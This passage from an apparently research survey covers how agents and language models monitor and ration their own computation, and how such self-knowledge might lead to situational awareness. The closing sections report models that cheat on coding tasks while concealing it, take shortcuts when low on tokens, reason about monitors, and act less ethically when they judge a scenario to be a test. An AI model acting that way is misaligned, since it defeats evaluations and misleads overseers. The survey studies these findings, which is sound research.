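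That comparison has a weakness, because the plans scored 51 percent when cycles began and 68 percent at the comparable times, so those in cycles had more room to improve and might have improved faster anyway. Taufeeque and colleagues' interventions are more convincing. When they made the network process the opening position for six extra steps before it could move, about 75 percent of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced individual cycles with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty, the more often the networks stood still, while the total number of steps spent cycling or standing still hardly changed.

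So the Sokoban network does seem to walk in circles to get more computation. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) distinguishes thinking that happens inside an agent's policy from thinking as an action the policy selects. The Sokoban network doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its computation per move is fixed but it can get more by choosing moves that leave the boxes where they are.

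### Whether anything represents "my plan is not ready"

After the six thinking steps, the network is much less likely to walk in circles, even though the board hasn't changed. As with the full memory, an internal state that changed during those steps must therefore control the cycles. That state could be a separate signal that the plan is unfinished, but it could also be the plan itself or a rough count of the steps since the level began.

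Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a related signal by training a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. The probe scored 31.0 percent, against 12.8 percent for always answering yes, and they conclude that the network doesn't represent whether it is in a cycle. This is weak evidence about readiness, because an agent might represent that its plan is unfinished without representing that it is walking in a circle. The probe's training data also left out the first five steps of each level, when most cycles start.

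A closer look at the network's parts has not revealed such a signal either. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of the network's memory, each laid out like the game's grid, and could label 75 of them. Most of these hold parts of the paths of the agent or the boxes, and the rest hold the next move or the positions of objects. None has a label like "plan unfinished", but a signal could be in the 21 unlabelled channels or spread across several others.

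The mechanism found in the network suggests how it could delay acting without a signal that more thinking is needed. Channels for different directions suppress one another, and the strongest determines where a box goes. If a plan is incomplete, perhaps no channel is strong enough to make the agent push a box, and it keeps walking until one is. This is a conjecture, but it fits another observation. When a level has become unsolvable, the network walks in circles until time runs out. More thinking can't help at that point, so the lack of a strong enough channel explains this behaviour better than a signal that more thinking is needed.

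Deciding between these explanations would require a better label than "in a cycle". At each step, researchers could copy the network, run the copy for six more thinking steps, and record whether its plan changes. They could then train a simple probe to predict the result from the original network's internal state. To meet Li and colleagues' criteria, this probe would have to do better than one given only the board, because some levels look hard from the start.

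Two interventions could separate the explanations. Researchers could damage the plan late in a level, when the agent would normally be pushing boxes. If the cycles depended only on a step count, the agent would not start walking in circles again. Researchers could also leave the plan intact and change only the suspected signal. If the agent then walked in circles with a finished plan, and pushed too early with an unfinished one, the network would have a signal about its own planning that is separate from the plan. Without such a result, the evidence supports at most an implicit signal, which may be the plan itself.

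### Learning when to stop

Designers can also give a network an explicit choice about how long to think and let training determine how it chooses. In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) built networks that refine an internal representation of the situation up to eight times before acting. After each refinement, a small component computes a probability of stopping from the representation. Training adjusts this component according to the reward that follows and a penalty for each refinement. Across twelve tasks, the networks used 3.3 refinements on average.

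Salla and Stepputtis tested whether the networks think longer where it matters by forcing them to stop after one refinement on the decisions where they would have used the most. In the nine tasks where adaptive stopping had beaten a fixed schedule, this lowered average reward by 0.089, while cutting short the same number of randomly chosen decisions lowered it by 0.043. Most of the difference arose because the targeted decisions lost more refinements. When both groups lost the same number of refinements, the average gap shrank to 0.012, though it remained visible in seven tasks. The stopping component therefore carries some information about where further computation helps. The Sokoban network could be tested similarly by preventing it from walking in circles when it normally would, and comparing the damage with that from removing the same number of steps elsewhere.

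The stopping component reads only the network's internal representation, so it responds to the state of the computation. It doesn't calculate the value of another computation. The networks do estimate the expected reward after each refinement, and the difference between successive estimates gives something like that value, but Salla and Stepputtis use the difference only for analysis. A network needs a signal for when to stop, and reward can train that signal directly.

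They also tested a version closer to a self-model, in which the stopping component learned to predict whether the next refinement would change the chosen action. This is a prediction about the network's own computation, the third grade, although the designers chose what it should predict. The predicting version did about as well as the one trained by reward, with the two scoring 0.5208 and 0.5209 on a maze task and 0.4527 and 0.4579 on a block-stacking task. It also used more refinements on all seven tasks compared. Predicting its own next step gave the network no visible advantage over a plain stopping signal, at least on tasks like those it had trained on.

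### Scoring one's own competence

A signal to stop thinking doesn't show how good the agent's answer would be. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) gave their agent a score for this. The agent has a fast reactive policy, which acts at once but has trained on only half of the tasks, and a slow planner, which works on all of them. A meta-policy decides whether to react or to plan a short, medium or long way ahead. Planning takes half a unit of time for each step of the plan, and the agent aims to reach a goal as quickly as possible.

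The reactive policy consists of four networks that learned from the same planner. On tasks with continuous movement, the score measures how much their proposed actions differ. On tasks with separate moves, it measures how uncertain their averaged prediction is. The networks tend to agree in situations like those they trained on, so a high score suggests that the reactive policy is likely to fail. The meta-policy receives only the score, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice and a short history of all three.

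In a simplified Sokoban with three boxes, the agent needed 24.3 units of time on average, including planning, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed planning length and 133.0 for always reacting. The average rose to 73.9 without the score and to 110.7 without the history. In a robot-arm task, removing the score raised the time from 12.2 to 16.1. Removing it had little effect in two of the other three tasks, and Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the agent can partly replace the score by watching whether it is getting closer to the goal. A lack of progress is some evidence that the agent's reactions aren't working, even if nothing inside the agent measures their reliability.

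In another experiment, Labiosa and Hanna let the reactive policy keep learning from the planner's moves. As it improved, the score fell and the meta-policy switched to reacting more often, until it stopped planning altogether. The tasks hadn't become easier, so the score fell because the agent had changed. This answers an objection like the one Perner made about monkeys, that the score only measures how difficult the situation is. The score is therefore an estimate of the agent's own competence, the second grade, though an imperfect one, because four networks trained on the same examples could all give high confidence to the same wrong move.

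The designers built in this estimate of the agent's own competence by choosing four networks and deciding how to calculate the score. Training only taught the meta-policy how to use it. The experiment therefore shows that such an estimate is useful for deciding when to think, but not that an agent has to develop one.

An agent can also decide how long to think based mainly on the state of its environment. Muppidi and colleagues examined when their gating policy, which sets the planner's thinking time, chose to plan for longer. In Tetris, it acted at once when the board was nearly empty and usually planned when the board was about a quarter full or more. In Pac-Man, it acted at once when a ghost was close and planned longest when the ghosts were far away. In the games with a clock, it also used the time left, choosing the search that used the least computation much more often with 300 ticks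 left than with 4,100. Time left is an estimate of the agent's own resources, but the designers supplied it as an input.

### What each network used

Sometimes the designer chooses how an agent's resources are divided. In *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Tamborski and Abel (2025) gave a planning agent 500 units of memory to split between a model of its environment and a plan. The agent did best with roughly half for each, but the experimenters found this by trying different splits, and they left it to future work to have the agent find one itself. A designer's knowledge of an agent can therefore produce a good division of resources even if the agent has no such knowledge.

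| Agent | What it controls | Information used | Built in or learned | Highest grade shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved memory network | Whether to take a test | Whether a pattern is still stored | Evolved, with a constant input to help | Signal |
| Sokoban network | When to start pushing boxes | Unknown, perhaps the plan itself | Learned | At most an implicit signal |
| Network with learned stopping | Number of refinements | Its current representation | Stopping component built in, its signal learned | Signal |
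| Same network, predictive version | Number of refinements | Whether the next one will leave the action unchanged | Learned from a target the designers chose | Predictive model |
| Agent with a meta-policy | Whether to react or plan | Uncertainty of its reactive policy | Score built in, its use learned | Estimate |
| Gating policy | Planning time | The game, the planner's outputs and time left | Inputs built in, their use learned | Estimate |
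| Agent with divided memory | Nothing, since the division is fixed | None | Set by the experimenters | None |

The first two networks in the table, which had to find information about themselves on their own, developed no more than a signal. But the memory test, at least, hardly required more. The reward for declining was always 0.3, and a single fixed threshold requires only a signal, as in the theorems about competence at many tasks.

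A better test would vary the reward for declining from trial to trial and show it to the network. With the accuracies above, a network that knows only whether it has a memory should take every test when that reward is below 0.20, decline every test when it is above 0.81, and in between take the test only when it has a memory. If memories fade gradually, a network that could estimate how far its own had faded would get more reward, because it could take tests on weaker memories when the reward for declining is 0.3 than when it is 0.7. Evolution would then favor networks that make this estimate.

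## Language-model agents that manage their own reasoning and memory

The stakes for language models already vary from task to task. One user wants a reply in seconds, while another wants the model to spend hours checking a proof. But language models are trained on a great deal of writing about minds, memory and artificial intelligence, so when a model describes its own limits correctly, the description may come from that writing rather than from the model's own state.

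### What the model decides and what the software decides

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. It controls how long it thinks by continuing the trace or ending it. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, could not control this length when instructed to. In an experiment from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the prompt gave the model a budget of between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens and told it to keep track of the budget, but the average response length didn't follow it. According to *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), instructions still don't reliably hold reasoning models to a limit. Software can enforce one by ending the trace after a set number of tokens and making the model answer. With a suitable cut-off, three small models solved more programming tasks than when they chose when to stop.

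Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, give a model more control over its memory by copying its context into a file that it can edit with ordinary commands. Every edit changes what the model reads on its next turn. Models used this to delete failed searches, keep scoreboards of other agents' progress and write small functions for shortening old results. In one set of tasks, a 27-billion-parameter model's context typically grew to 17,600 of the 32,000 tokens available. A smaller model from the same family made no edits in half of these tasks, and its context typically reached 30,200 tokens.

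The software often still signals when the model should act. In *Editing as Language* (2026), a reminder appears when the context is 70 percent full and a stricter one at 95 percent. Neither reminder includes a number, so each serves only as a cue. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents receive an exact count of their remaining tokens after every step. They must also state how many tokens the next step will use. The software can't supply this estimate, so the agents have to make a small prediction about their own computation.

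Some agents also hand work to other copies of the same model. In one built by Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026, *Thinking Before Thinking*), a controller decides what the other copies, called workers, should do, but the software makes the controller plan before every assignment.

| Decision | Who makes it | Source of information about the agent's state |
|---|---|---|
| How long to reason | The model, unless software ends the trace | The trace and the model's internal activity |
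| How many tokens to spend on a step | The model | A running count from the software |
| What to keep in the context | The model, within a limit set by the software | Reminders or size readings from the software |
| What work to delegate | The controller | The remaining budget from the software, and the workers' results |
| Whether to plan first | The software | None |

### Training a model to reason economically

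De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to reason only when it helps. They score a trace $z$ by how much it raises the model's own probability of the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$, minus a cost for its length $l(z)$:

$$R(z) = \log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z).$$

This is a version of the value of computation. With natural logarithms, a trace that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 gains 1.39 before the deduction for the computation it uses, while one that raises it from 0.8 to 0.9 gains 0.12. The model writes four traces for each question, and De Sabbata and colleagues train it on those that score above average. They then repeat the process.

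The reported token savings were 20 to 37 percent in an early version of the work and 23 to 45 percent in a later one. One 8-billion-parameter model used an average of 146 tokens per answer, compared with 215 after a similar training method that selected traces only for reaching the right answer. The model was about equally accurate in both cases.

De Sabbata and colleagues found that the model reasoned less on questions it could already answer, as it had to do to succeed. Which questions those are depends partly on the model, so the length of its traces might reflect a signal about its own ability. But the researchers also found that reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. A model that had learned to write out its arithmetic and answer common-sense questions immediately would show much of the same pattern, using only facts about the questions. The formula does use the model's probability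 of answering correctly, but that calculation happens during training, like the theorist's calculation for the broken simulator, and the trained model needn't repeat it.

Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, studied the same kind of judgement in agents that edit software. Their opening example is an agent that re-reads an entire website project to replace one icon. They propose that an agent should estimate how much of the project a task involves, try the smallest edit that might work, and look further only if a check fails. This method solved all 121 tasks in a simulator, at 85 percent lower cost than reading every file and 16 percent lower cost than a more selective method. Costs also fell in a smaller test with the language model GPT-4o.

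The estimate in the simulator comes from a simple rule that looks for phrases such as "across the codebase" and sometimes runs one search. When Yin and Feng reworded the instructions to remove those phrases, the rule's accuracy fell from 85 to 67 percent. The method still solved every task, and its cost rose by only 9 percent, because failed checks showed which tasks were larger than they looked. So this agent needs no information about itself and only rough information about the task. By design, every method in the simulator could make an edit once it had seen the right files, so differences in ability could not affect the results. A real agent that is good at some kinds of edit and bad at others would gain more from an estimate of its own competence.

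### A controller that checks other copies of itself

The controller that Dahal and colleagues built goes through four stages before each round of work. It updates a short summary of what the workers have achieved, lists possible next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and writes instructions for the workers. Neither the controller nor the workers had any special training. Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with one that had the same workers but chose each action in a single step.

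In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't read. With GPT-5.5 and up to 1,200 model calls each, the four-stage agent passed 71.5 percent of tests and the simpler agent passed 63.7 percent. With Claude Opus 4.8 and a limit of 400 calls, the four-stage agent did worse, passing 56.6 percent against 62.7, probably because planning used up calls that the workers needed. A better agent might skip the planning when it has few calls. This agent doesn't make that choice because its software runs all four stages every time, and this fixed sequence ends the regress of deciding how to decide.

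The software supplies the controller's remaining budget, but the controller has to judge which results to trust. Each worker ends its output with a confidence rating, and the controller gives its own verdict after reading the work. Dahal and colleagues measured how often the ratings and the verdicts ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one, using proofs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The workers' ratings did so 55 percent of the time and the controller's verdicts 88 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

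The controller and the workers were the same language model, so Gemini was a far better judge of these proofs as a reader than as their author. The controller saw only the workers' text, not their internal states. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed a smaller gap, and on one set of problems GPT-5.5 showed almost none. But at least for Gemini, the most useful information for controlling the computation came from inspecting its output.

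### Time, length and the room that remains

Researchers have also asked models directly about their own computation. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models estimated how long they had just taken to write a response. GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds on average when it had taken 19. A small open model estimated 30 seconds on average when it had taken 27, but its estimates were uncorrelated with the actual times, so the close average was probably a coincidence.

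Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested three recent agents on 222 tasks. They asked each agent to work for a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours, and let it consult a clock. In separate runs without a stated time, they compared the time each agent took with the time it had predicted. The table gives each agent's typical error as a factor, where 1 is perfect.

| Agent | Working for the requested time | Forecasting its own time |
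|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.18 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.77 | 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.86 | 2.6 |

Astra controlled its time best although its forecasts were poor. Like the integrator that adjusted an agent's thinking time, it could succeed by comparing the clock with the target, without predicting its own speed. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it went to sleep after apparently finishing, so part of its success came from waiting. Fable forecast best but controlled its time worst. Its results may be weak evidence of its abilities, since it mostly worked for as long as the task needed, whatever the user had asked.

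When asked afterwards how long a run had taken, the agents relied on timestamps and similar clues in their transcripts. Sol's estimates were typically off by 7 percent with these clues and by a factor of 5.4 without them. Astra's and Fable's were off by a factor of about 2.6 without the clues.

Elapsed time is unusually hard for a language model to sense. A faster machine can run the same computation, with the same internal states, in half the time, so those states don't determine how many seconds have passed. At best, the model could estimate the time from how much it has written and a guess at its speed.

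The length of the context is a fairer test, because the model does process every token in it. Shao and colleagues gave three models prompts of different lengths and asked how many tokens each contained. For longer prompts, the models kept giving the same few answers, such as 6,200 or 9,800, which Shao and colleagues suspect come from patterns in the training data. Telling the models the count partway through the prompt improved their estimates, and later hints helped more. Xu and colleagues also found large errors when they removed their dashboard.

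Forecasting future use is even harder. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), eight models inspected a software problem and predicted how many tokens they would need to fix it. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and the predictions were generally too low. The agents in *AgentTime*, by contrast, usually expected to take longer than they did. The models and tasks differed, but these opposite errors don't suggest that the models used one good internal estimate of effort.

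In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents revise such forecasts as they worked. The researchers replayed recordings of complete runs up to a certain point, told the model how much it had used, and asked it for a range for how much more it would use. The model could also answer that success was impossible. In each of four environments, all five models underestimated the remaining use more often than they overestimated it. In failed runs, they still judged success possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

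### Their chance of success

Models are overconfident in most tests where they judge whether they will succeed. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models saw only the description of a computer task and predicted their chance of completing it. Their predictions exceeded their success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), models could keep or delegate each question, and every model kept more than it could answer correctly.

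Seeing their own progress helps agents judge their success more accurately. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models controlled agents that carry out multi-step tasks in an environment. The models first forecast near-complete success, then lowered their forecasts as they worked. Their judgements after finishing were more accurate than their forecasts, but still too favourable. An agent can make this kind of improvement by observing the results of its actions, as Labiosa and Hanna's agent did by checking whether it was getting closer to its goal.

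The number of steps an agent takes, which an outside observer can count, can predict failure as well as the agent's stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small agents on household tasks in a text-based game. For two untrained agents, stated confidence correctly ranked a successful and a failed attempt at the same task about 65 percent of the time. The number of steps ranked them correctly 75 percent of the time for one agent and 68 percent for the other. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes that stated confidence is too unreliable for a model to use in pruning its own reasoning.

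Poor estimates can still be useful for control. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs that the model had labeled impossible, they saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens used in failed runs, while the success rate fell by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model on examples of such judgements. Its accuracy in judging whether it would succeed rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent, and they infer that the ability was already latent in the model. Much of the rise may simply reflect the model learning to call more tasks impossible. If the untrained model called nearly every task possible, a model that called every task impossible would have scored about 75 percent. Predicting the remaining cost was harder to teach. After further training, the ranges the model predicted contained the true cost only 47 percent of the time.

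### Concepts inserted into a model's activations

A model might have better information about itself than its numerical estimates suggest. Introspection experiments test whether a model's reports depend on its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this on Anthropic's models by changing their activations, the internal activity from which a model computes its output.

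Lindsey found the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, by subtracting a model's activations on ordinary text from its activations on text in capitals. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and added the pattern in some trials. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. They reported it before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so they can't have inferred it from their own output.

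In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 replied that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model replied that the word was intended. This test is closer to real control, because an agent could use the same check to catch its own mistakes. Both Opus models are well behind today's best, and Lindsey stresses that they usually failed such tests.

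In other experiments, models predict their own behaviour. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as which word would come fifth in their reply to a prompt, without letting them write out any reasoning. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no such advantage for broader patterns of behaviour. An outside model given a record of a model's behaviour in earlier tests predicted that model's behaviour slightly better than the model itself did, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.19 respectively.

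These results needn't conflict. A model can predict its next few words by starting to compute them, which another model can't do, but this method doesn't let it predict how it will behave across a long set of tests. Because the model predicts its next words by running itself, its success doesn't show that it contains a separate self-model.

The third kind of experiment resembles the ones in which monkeys could decline a test. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) introduces the Delegate Game, in which a model first sees how well a simulated teammate answers 50 questions. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the most correct answers as a team. Talking convincingly about its confidence doesn't improve its score. Ackerman measured how closely the model's decisions followed its own uncertainty on the same questions, after controlling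 for visible signs of difficulty. The strongest correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5, so some models have a weak internal signal of confidence and act on it, but they also relied heavily on how difficult a question looked.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, the software tells the model that its previous answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. To do well, the model has to work out what it would have answered. Of the 12 model versions in Ackerman's analysis of strategies, only three, all from OpenAI, succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that simpler strategies couldn't explain.

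### The objection that the tests don't require introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such results don't establish introspection in a strong sense, which they say has two requirements. The model must have privileged access, meaning that its report depends on internal information that nobody could get from the input alone. It must also perform second-order computation, meaning that it represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

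Singh and colleagues first challenge a 2025 experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model read sentences labelled according to its own activations and then predicted the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only a basic encoding of the words, before the model had processed them in context. The classifiers predicted the labels about as well as the model did, or better, so the task didn't require privileged access. When Singh and colleagues used labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did barely better than always giving the most common label.

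In Lindsey's injection experiment, the input is the same with and without an injection, so a model must use its internal state to detect one. But it could pass by noticing only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, while leaving its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought in these trials. Even when "interference through the prompt" was a possible answer, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't rule it out.

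Lindsey's work contains a partial reply. In one experiment, the models could copy a sentence correctly and also name a concept injected while they read it. They could therefore distinguish the injected concept from the text, which takes more than a general ability to detect that something is odd. But the two studies used different models, and Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the version of Claude that Lindsey used. Lindsey also agrees that the experiments give only indirect evidence that the models represent their own states *as* states.

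The objection matters less for the control of computation than for introspection. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could follow a rule of reporting tampering whenever its activations became unusually large, without monitoring anything in their sense. An agent that used this rule to decide when to recheck its work would still have a signal, the first of the five grades. Ackerman's results are likewise evidence for a weak signal, or perhaps a poor estimate. A model's prediction of its next few words is a forecast of its own computation. None of these experiments shows that a model uses a separate, explicit model of itself.

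### Pressure to control computation, or text about minds

Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, survey many more such studies and find no agreement on how far these abilities go or how training shapes them. The origin of the abilities is just as uncertain. Lindsey warns that the training text gives models a "playbook" for acting like introspective agents. GPT-5's guess of 32 seconds seems to come from such a playbook, since it is a plausible time for an AI to take but an inaccurate estimate of the time it took. The recurring guesses about context length seem to come from one too.

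Learning from text can't explain all the results, because nothing Lindsey's models had read could tell them which trials contained an injection. Ackerman and Lindsey both found that the abilities also depend heavily on the training that follows learning from text. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that Astra's control of its time may come from practice with instructions about duration, though they didn't test this. The best evidence for pressure to control computation as an explanation still comes from the model that Xu and colleagues trained to manage its context. It became better at noticing when the context needed attention, although the training didn't reward it for noticing.

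An experiment by Naphade and colleagues points to a third source, since ordinary practice in giving answers also taught a small model to predict them. They trained the model to begin its answer to each of 500 questions with a randomly chosen word. Afterwards it was much better at predicting what its first word would be, although the training had included no questions about the model itself.

### The same model with and without a budget

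To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks, make only some of them ration their computation, and then compare the copies' self-knowledge. Two teams have already done parts of this experiment. De Sabbata and colleagues used two training methods that differ mainly in whether they penalize token use. Shao and colleagues trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for saving computation. Both teams compared accuracy and computation used, but not self-knowledge.

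The experiment would need at least three copies of the model. One should reason without penalty, one should face a fixed penalty for reasoning, and one should face a penalty that the prompt states and that changes with each question. As with the assistant deciding whether to check its answer, a fixed penalty requires only a signal, but a varying penalty requires an estimate, in this case of the model's chance of answering correctly without reasoning. None of the copies should have a dashboard.

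The questions must contain no sign of their difficulty, or the copies could succeed by judging the questions alone. One solution would be to invent several thousand facts and train each copy on a different random half. A copy could work out each missing fact by reasoning from a long set of clues. Whether a copy can recall a particular fact without reasoning would then depend only on its training, so an outside model couldn't predict it from the question.

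After training, researchers could ask each copy to estimate its chance of answering correctly without reasoning, and try to recover the same quantity from its activations with a simple probe. They could then alter the activity that the probe reads and see whether this changes how long the copy reasons. If pressure to ration computation produces self-models, the copy with the varying penalty on computation should have the most accurate estimate, and changing that estimate should change how long it reasons. If all the copies' estimates are equally accurate, the self-knowledge probably comes from text or from ordinary practice in answering questions.

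The result could also be mixed. The copy with the varying price might choose exactly the right questions to reason about and still report its confidence inaccurately when asked. It would then have an estimate it could use to control its reasoning but couldn't put into words.

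## From a model of one's computation to situational awareness

A language model could estimate its chance of answering a question correctly without knowing that it is a language model, or that a company is testing it. Knowing those facts is part of situational awareness, an AI system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, which it uses to choose what to do. This is the highest of the five grades of self-representation. Safety researchers care about it because a system that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests.

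### General and self-locating knowledge

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of information involved in situational awareness. One is general information about the world, including how companies train AI systems. The other is self-locating information, which places the system in that world, for instance as a model that a particular company is training in a particular month. Carlsmith is investigating whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, so his definition also requires the system to understand what its training rewards.

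A system can have either kind of information without the other. An assistant might be able to explain in detail how companies test AI agents with invented email accounts, yet open an account full of obviously invented messages and treat them all as real. It has the general knowledge but hasn't applied it to its own situation. A warehouse robot, on the other hand, might know that it is unit 7, that it is at dock 3 and that its battery will last two more hours, and use this to plan its route, without knowing what a robot or a company is.

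A model may also state facts about itself without using them. Developers train models to produce sentences such as "I'm GPT-4, a language model trained by OpenAI", and a model might learn such a sentence only as the right reply to a certain question. Carlsmith is wary of relying on that explanation, and thinks we should assume by default that the model understands the claim if it fits with everything else the model does. For example, a model that gives June 2026 as the end of its training data, and searches the web when someone asks about an election that October, is using what it knows about itself.

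### Five steps from control to awareness

If an agent needs a self-model to control its computation well, situational awareness might follow. The argument would go like this:

1. An agent with limited resources must control its computation.
2. To do this well, it needs information about its own state.
3. That information becomes available to its general reasoning.
4. The agent connects it with what it knows about AI systems.
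5. It draws conclusions about its circumstances.

The theorems about regulators and capable agents concern only the need for information. The rest of the argument is conjecture, and each step holds for only some agents. The number of tokens an agent has left is a good test case, because the agent can treat it as just a number or as a clue to where it is running.

An agent has to control its computation only if nothing else does. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens, and its output stops when it reaches that limit, so on a long task the model has to limit what it reads and writes. For several newer models, Anthropic's servers can automatically summarise the earlier parts of a conversation, which lets the task continue past the limit without the model deciding anything.

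To ration well, an agent needs information about its state if the best choice depends on that state. Anthropic's software gives Sonnet 4.5 this information by reporting, after each tool use, how many tokens remain. Fortune (2025) reported that Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, had seen Sonnet 4.5 take shortcuts or leave tasks unfinished because it underestimated its remaining tokens. When Cognition switched on a limit of a million tokens but still capped use at 200,000, the model worked normally again. By contrast, an assistant that handles separate jobs of about 5,000 tokens, each starting with an empty context, should do the same thing however many tokens remain.

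Sonnet 4.5 reads its token count as text, so its general reasoning can use the number to plan, calculate or warn the user. A signal inside the network may be less accessible to that reasoning. *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?*, an article about research on Claude, describes a pattern of internal activity, labelled "desperate" by the researchers, that appeared when the model recognised it was using up its token budget. When the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, the model wrote broken code and tried to cheat on programming tasks, sometimes with no change in how it presented its work. A signal connected with a resource can therefore affect behaviour without appearing in the model's reports, although the model may have been able to reason about the signal and just not mentioned it.

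What an agent can learn about the world from its token budget depends on how developers assign budgets and what else the agent knows. In an earlier version of Anthropic's guide, the budget was 200,000 tokens as standard, 500,000 in the enterprise version of the Claude app, and a million for selected organisations. Suppose these made up 70, 20 and 10 percent of conversations. A model that knew the three sizes could tell from its budget which group its conversation was in, gaining 1.16 bits on average. If it saw 500,000, it could also infer that it was probably talking to someone at work. In the newer version of the guide, the budget depends only on the model. Every conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 starts with a million tokens, so that model can't learn anything from the number about where it is running.

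A model may also use its own behaviour as evidence about its situation. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a model that sometimes inferred what its training had rewarded from how it behaved during that training. The gating policy in Speed Hex can't do anything similar, because it reads a clock but has no knowledge of AI systems to connect the time to.

An agent that thinks about its circumstances may still draw the wrong conclusion, or none. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a test in which an unreleased version of OpenAI's model o3 was told not to use code for its intermediate calculations. The model considered using code anyway, reasoned that a monitor would see it, and decided to obey. Here a conclusion about its circumstances shaped how the model computed, whereas the argument in this section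 runs from a model of one's computation to conclusions about one's circumstances. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns, and the model showed no awareness in any of those turns that it was in real use.

The argument can succeed only for an agent with broad general knowledge, because a token count alone contains no information about companies, tests or users. Such an agent has many clues besides the count. For example, a model that has never had to ration its computation can recognise a test from an implausible email.

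### Where else self-knowledge could come from

Training text gives models general knowledge about AI, but it is a poor source of self-locating knowledge. Carlsmith illustrates this in a footnote addressed to any model that might train on it. He writes that the model is at OpenAI, running on a certain Microsoft server, then admits that he made up the details and that the model might be at Google instead. Every model that trains on the footnote reads the same words, so none can use them to locate itself.

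Developers can supply the missing information directly. They train models to give their own names, and they often begin a conversation with a system prompt, which contains instructions and information about what the model is and whom it is serving. Carlsmith expects developers to provide much of this information because useful assistants need it. A robot butler has to know where its body is so that it doesn't knock over plants, what time it is so that it can schedule appointments, and what it can do so that it can judge which tasks to accept. Software that answers someone's email needs much of the same knowledge, while coding seems to need less. Judging its own abilities is the only one of the butler's needs that resembles controlling computation.

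*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an online essay, suggests two more origins. One is the need to predict one's own actions. Events in a long task depend partly on the agent's later actions, so an agent that predicts events well should learn to predict itself. For example, a coding agent that writes a helper function should anticipate how it will use the function an hour later.

The other is the need to deal with people who predict the agent. A chess player who has left a piece undefended, and sees that the opponent hasn't noticed, may play the next move quickly to look unconcerned. To do this, the player needs a model of how the opponent sees them. Training by reward could create similar pressure, because an AI model does better if it anticipates what users and graders expect of it. The essay gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognised test scenarios as artificial. It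 avoided unethical actions when it thought the scenario was a trap, but was more willing to choose them when it thought it was a puzzle or a simulation. This suggests that the model responds to what it thinks the designers want, but it doesn't show how the model acquired that ability.

### Whether predicting text rewards self-knowledge

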